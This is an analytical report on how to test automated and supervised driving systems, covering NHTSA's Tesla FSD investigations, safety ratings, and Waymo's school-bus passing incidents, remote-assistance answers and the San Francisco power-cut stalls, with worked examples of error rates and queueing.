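*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) lists 47 collisions and minor contacts over 6.1 million miles, from a period when most of Waymo's cars still had a person at the wheel. Of these, 18 happened on the road, and the other 29 occurred in simulations where engineers removed the driver's intervention. Counting only the real contacts would have missed 62% of the total.

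A simulation's result depends on how the simulated people behave. A worker who sees the car coming may jump back, so a simulation in which the worker stands still could turn a near miss into a death. Engineers can vary the behavior across many runs and report the range of results. Volvo did this for the Tempe crash, with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. Its standard emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstated the system's performance. In a track test by Thatcham Research, the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it, which supports Volvo's result.

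Uber also replayed the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that the changes worked on the crash that prompted them, but it is weak evidence that they would work in other scenes.

If the car wrongly drove past a paddle but nobody intervened and nothing happened, replay cannot find the error, because no takeover marks the recording for review. Replay also does not show whether the driver could have done better. A supervising driver must respond to surprising behaviour by their own car, whereas a model driver such as Waymo's NIEON responds to surprising behaviour by other road users.

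### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla

NHTSA has been examining both cases in its investigations of FSD. One investigation concerns poor visibility, where the driver depends on a warning. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

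The case is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras and has software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

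A computer should recognise a blinded camera more easily than a misunderstood paddle, so this record gives little reason to expect reliable warnings about harder errors. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA noted that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to act. It asked Tesla how much time passed between an obstruction appearing and the system detecting it, between detection and alert, and between alert and disengagement. With those figures, investigators could check whether drivers had even the 2.7 seconds that an average takeover requires.

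The other investigation, into traffic violations, began in October 2025 with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes the main types: cars drove through red lights, entered oncoming lanes, or went straight from turn-only lanes. Several red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable misreading. Tesla has since taken action there.

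The agency's central question is whether a car can act so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to supervise it. In some incidents, the car stopped correctly at the red light and then drove off. A driver who has just watched the car stop has good reason to relax. If the car pulls away at 2 m/s² and the driver needs 2.7 seconds to brake, it will have moved about seven metres by then and may be in the path of crossing traffic.

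By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should show how FSD classified each signal, whether that was accurate, what the display showed and what the driver did. Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. These questions come close to a proper test of FSD and the driver together, because they separate the misreading, the warning and the driver's response.

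The data are hard to collect, even for Tesla. In January 2026 the company asked for more time because a keyword search for traffic violations had returned many irrelevant records. People still had to review 8,313 records by hand, according to a table of extensions from NHTSA (2026). The agency gave Tesla until 23 February to submit that part of its answer.

In October 2026, NHTSA opened a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, about Tesla's driverless taxis. These taxis can't rely on a supervising driver to slow them down.

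### Ratings and rules for supervised systems

Investigations start after something has gone wrong, but UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets conditions that a supervised system must meet before a carmaker can sell it in countries that apply the regulation. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged. In the original version, it must prompt drivers who look away or take their hands off the wheel for about five seconds, and escalate the warnings if they don't respond. Approval also includes track and road tests of how the car responds to other road users, but the driver remains responsible for whatever the car misses.

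Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, introduced a separate grading for assisted driving in 2020. It scores how well the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged. The lower score counts, because good assistance can't make up for a driver who has stopped watching. Tesla's Model 3 got 87 out of 100 for assistance that year but only 36 for engagement, so its combined score was 36. The assistance tests cover things such as speed limits, bends and cars cutting in, which require some understanding of the road but little knowledge of what people's gestures mean.

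IIHS rates only the safeguards, deliberately leaving out how well the sensors identify obstacles. It checks, among other things, whether the system detects that the driver's eyes or hands are elsewhere, how quickly it escalates its alerts, and whether it slows the car if nobody responds. In the first round, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor and only one acceptable.

| Test or investigation | Driver's attention | Understanding of the scene |
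|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes | In part, through responses to other road users |
| Euro NCAP | Yes | In part, through speed limits, bends and traffic |
| IIHS | Yes | No |
| NHTSA, poor visibility | Whether the driver got a timely warning | Only whether the car recognises that it can't see |
| NHTSA, traffic violations | Whether the driver had time to act | Yes, for signals, signs and lane markings |

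A test of the driver and system together could add the worker under the green light to the track experiment by Victor and colleagues. After half an hour of uneventful driving, each participant would meet a worker holding up a STOP paddle, and the car would not stop on its own. If 12 of 60 participants failed to brake, we would estimate that drivers miss about 20% of such errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32%. If separate tests showed that the system ignores the paddle in 5% of encounters, the driver and system together would fail in about 1%.

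Multiplying the two figures assumes that drivers are as likely to notice the worker in scenes the system misreads as in other scenes. At dusk, in rain or with a van in the way, the drivers and the system will both do worse, so they will fail together more than 1% of the time. Testers therefore have to measure how often drivers notice the worker in the scenes the system misreads.

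## What happens when the car asks a remote person?

A driverless car that can't interpret the worker's STOP paddle can stop and send a question to a person in an office, who looks through its cameras. Remote assistance only works if the software detects its own uncertainty and the car has time to wait for an answer. The car in the Santa Monica collision had no time to ask.

Much of what is public about the practice comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), in which US Senator Edward J. Markey's office summarises seven companies' replies to his questions. The car sends live pictures and, at some companies, sound. The remote person responds with guidance, an approval or a clarification, for instance that the car may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out. The software still steers and brakes, and all seven companies claimed it would ignore dangerous advice.

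This division of work has exceptions. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The agents in the Philippines, half of the workforce, need a local driving licence but not a US one.

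None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars ask for help, but Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit for its own cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can give 8,400 answers an hour. With all 3,000 cars on the road, each could ask about 2.8 times an hour, or once every 21 minutes, before every agent was constantly busy.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must then stop and wait, usually in both directions. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of such a bus. It stopped at first, then drove across the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because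 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which most of its cars received in mid-September. The cars already had a function to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the path. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a correction, according to its recall report, published by NHTSA. All affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

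On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it planned a vehicle recall and whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at those times after documenting 19 illegal passes of school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In one case, the district wrote in a letter quoted by NHPR (2025), a Waymo passed the bus "while the student was still in the road".

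The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The November cases alone were not enough to show this, because the rollout lasted until the 17th and some of those cars may still have had the old software. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo listed 12 citations related to the defect, the last from 14 November, and no collisions.

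### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the next documented failure. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped on an undivided five-lane street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo with nobody inside came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

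Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and there was no crash.

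The Waymo had waited for an answer before moving, so the defect the company repaired in November probably doesn't explain what happened. Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence, or that a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither is a strong explanation on the evidence so far. The agent was in Michigan, Waymo's average delay for its US staff is 0.15 seconds each way, and the bus was already displaying its signals before the car sent its question. The NTSB account doesn't include the pictures the agent received or the time the agent took to answer. Investigators need both to determine whether the agent had a poor view or didn't look carefully.

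### Testing the bus, the signals, the question and the answer

The Atlanta car and the Austin car would both have passed a test that ended when they stopped, so a useful test has to run until the bus has switched off its lights and pulled in its stop arms.

Testers should vary the bus and the direction from which the car approaches it. When the car comes from a side street on the right, as in Atlanta, the bus may hide the stop arm on its left side, and the car has to rely on the flashing lights and the children at the door. The scenes should also include parked school buses with their lights off and yellow lorries, both of which the car should pass.

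Testers need video of the signals, because a flashing lamp is dark in some frames. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, covers school buses just before, during and at the end of loading, and any bus with its stop arm out. Testers can stage each phase, with traffic driving between the camera and the bus as it did in Austin. They also have to base the correct response on local law, because oncoming traffic often doesn't have to stop on a road with a central divider.

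The car asked the agent two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could have answered either. Testers could show agents the same clips with the two questions asked separately, and with "can't tell" as a third option that keeps the car waiting, then compare the errors. They should also check whether the car needs to ask. If its software already gives a 99% probability that the signals are on, waiting is safe and asking only adds a chance of a wrong answer.

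To test remote agents, a company can mix clips with known answers into their normal work, at the picture quality and delay they usually get. Testers would time each answer and count missed signals separately from false alarms. Some clips should show other drivers passing the bus. Four had done so by the time the agent in Novi answered, which may have suggested to the agent that nobody needed to stop.

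The car's ability to reject a remote agent's wrong answer also needs testing. On a closed track, testers can deliberately send the car a wrong "No" while a school bus's stop arms are out. Waymo told Markey that its software can reject an agent's suggestion, but in Austin the car acted on a wrong one.

### Did the repair work?

Violations continued after the recall. Blad reports that by late January the Austin district had counted 23 and Atlanta's schools had counted nine. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes another case on 25 March.

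On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall's remedy was adequate. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency found that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. It wants to know what caused them. Waymo replied in a statement carried by The Straits Times that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March.

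Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding. Even if we knew the total, learning that a majority of incidents came after the repair would tell us little about how well it worked, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and almost a year had passed since. The invented numbers below show how most incidents can come after a repair that helped a great deal.

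| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 10 | 30 |
| Encounters with stopped buses per week | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Illegal passes | 20 | 30 |
| Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters | 10 | 2.5 |

Here 60% of the passes come after the repair, even though the rate has fallen by three quarters. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the figure needed to calculate such a rate.

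We can check Waymo's reply the same way. Its chief safety officer spoke in January of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If we assume 3,000 encounters a week with stopped buses and about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, that makes about 60,000 encounters. No citations in that many would put the rate of cited passes below 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence, which would be good evidence of improvement. But a car normally gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer records the pass. If a third of the buses have cameras, the upper limit on the rate of all passes, cited or not, is about 1 in 6,700.

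Axios reports a stronger claim from December 2025, that the update had made Waymo's cars better than human drivers around stopped buses. That is a low standard in Austin, where drivers illegally pass the school district's 519 buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News. Waymo's 23 passes are a tiny share of that total, but its cars are also a tiny share of the traffic, so the comparison again depends on how often each group met a stopped bus.

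The repair could also have removed the defect introduced in August and left other causes in place. Waymo wrote in the recall report that its engineers had been analysing "increased rates" of such passes, which implies that some had happened before. The earliest of Atlanta's nine violations was in May 2025, three months before the faulty release. The wrong answer in January came from a person, and changing the car's priorities couldn't correct a person's mistake.

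To test the repair, testers should therefore replay the recorded failures with the new software and also run slightly changed versions, so that the car can't pass by fitting the recordings. Some of these scenes should include the remote agent. Testers should also look for new mistakes. Because the remedy stops the car from putting clearing the way above waiting for the bus, one scene might place an ambulance behind a Waymo that is waiting for a school bus. Engineers then need to repeat all the tests with every release, even if they haven't changed the code for buses, because the original defect came from a change to how the software predicted other road users.

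Such tests can be quick, but showing that a failure has become rare takes longer. Waymo's engineers identified the defect in October and began installing the correction on 5 November, after what the company calls "successful validation". To show with 95% confidence that a car passes a stopped bus in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. The entire fleet has 3,000 encounters a week, so this would take ten weeks. If the validation aimed at such a rate, it must have relied mostly on simulation or recordings. Only monitoring after the release could confirm the rate, and the software version would have to be recorded for every incident.

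That leaves open what the cars should do in the meantime. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop driving if it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. Waymo refused the district's request to stay off the roads during bus hours. Koopman notes that it could instead have put safety drivers in the cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

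A car can get remote help only if an agent is free. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car first asks an agent to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer.

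The first hours went fairly smoothly. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m., and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. It suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymos that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. That is about two stops per car, though the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

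A simple formula shows how quickly such a surge can overwhelm the staff:

helpers occupied = cars × time per answer / time between one car's requests

Suppose 800 cars each ask once every two hours and an answer takes 30 seconds. They occupy 800 × 30 / 7,200 ≈ 3 helpers on average. If every car asks once every four minutes because most of the lights are dark, they occupy 800 × 30 / 240 = 100 helpers. That is more than the roughly 70 agents Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later, and those agents also served other cities.

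With too few helpers, the queue grows until so many cars have stopped that the rest ask only as often as the helpers can answer. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has 50 helpers, who together can give 100 answers a minute. If each moving car asks every four minutes, 400 moving cars keep all the helpers busy. Of the other 400 cars, 50 are receiving an answer and 350 are waiting in the road, for 3.5 minutes on average.

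Testing a single car would not have exposed this, because stopping to ask is a reasonable response for one car at one dark junction. Testers need to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff under a shared cause of uncertainty, including how stopped cars affect each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who treats each car separately may have trouble clearing the jam.

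The delays also affected emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency wants the state to require emergency plans that companies and cities test together in exercises. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman similarly argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

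Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as without power, so that cars there ask less often. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check in places where the usual rule may not apply. During the power cut, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. A test of this change should include dark junctions with no officer, with a visible officer, and with an officer hidden behind a bus for a few seconds.

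### Is a human answer a sound oracle?

When a car asks a remote agent whether a bus has its signals on, it is using the agent as a test oracle during the drive. The agent in Austin approved a wrong response, so this oracle isn't sound. That raises the question of how far the car should rely on an answer that conflicts with its own sensors.

Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are on at 95%. Suppose also that agents are right 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

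0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

So even with a very good agent, a car that drives on after a "No" would pass an active school bus in more than a quarter of such cases. If a second agent also answers "No", the probability falls to about 0.8%, provided the two agents' mistakes are independent. They often won't be if both agents look at the same blurred picture. It would be safer to give the second agent a different camera view, or to keep the car waiting until the bus has left.

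This calculation needs an error rate from the scenes in which cars ask for help, because these are harder than average for people too. Markey's report contains no error rate. It does give average one-way connection delays, which range from 0.1 to at least 0.3 seconds. The average for Waymo's agents abroad is 0.25 seconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a maximum delay for remote assistance.

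For a stopped car, a tenth of a second matters much less than the several seconds a person may need to look and answer. Waymo told the California regulator that agents usually deal with requests "promptly", without giving a time. A bus can switch on its lights while an agent is still looking, so a "No" that was correct at first is wrong by the time it reaches the car. The car therefore has to keep checking the bus with its own sensors after it gets the answer.

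Agents' answers are also risky to use as reference answers for later tests. If Waymo had labelled the Austin drive with the agent's reply, the record would have shown a bus without active signals and a car that was right to pass it, even though the cameras on the bus recorded the stop arms.
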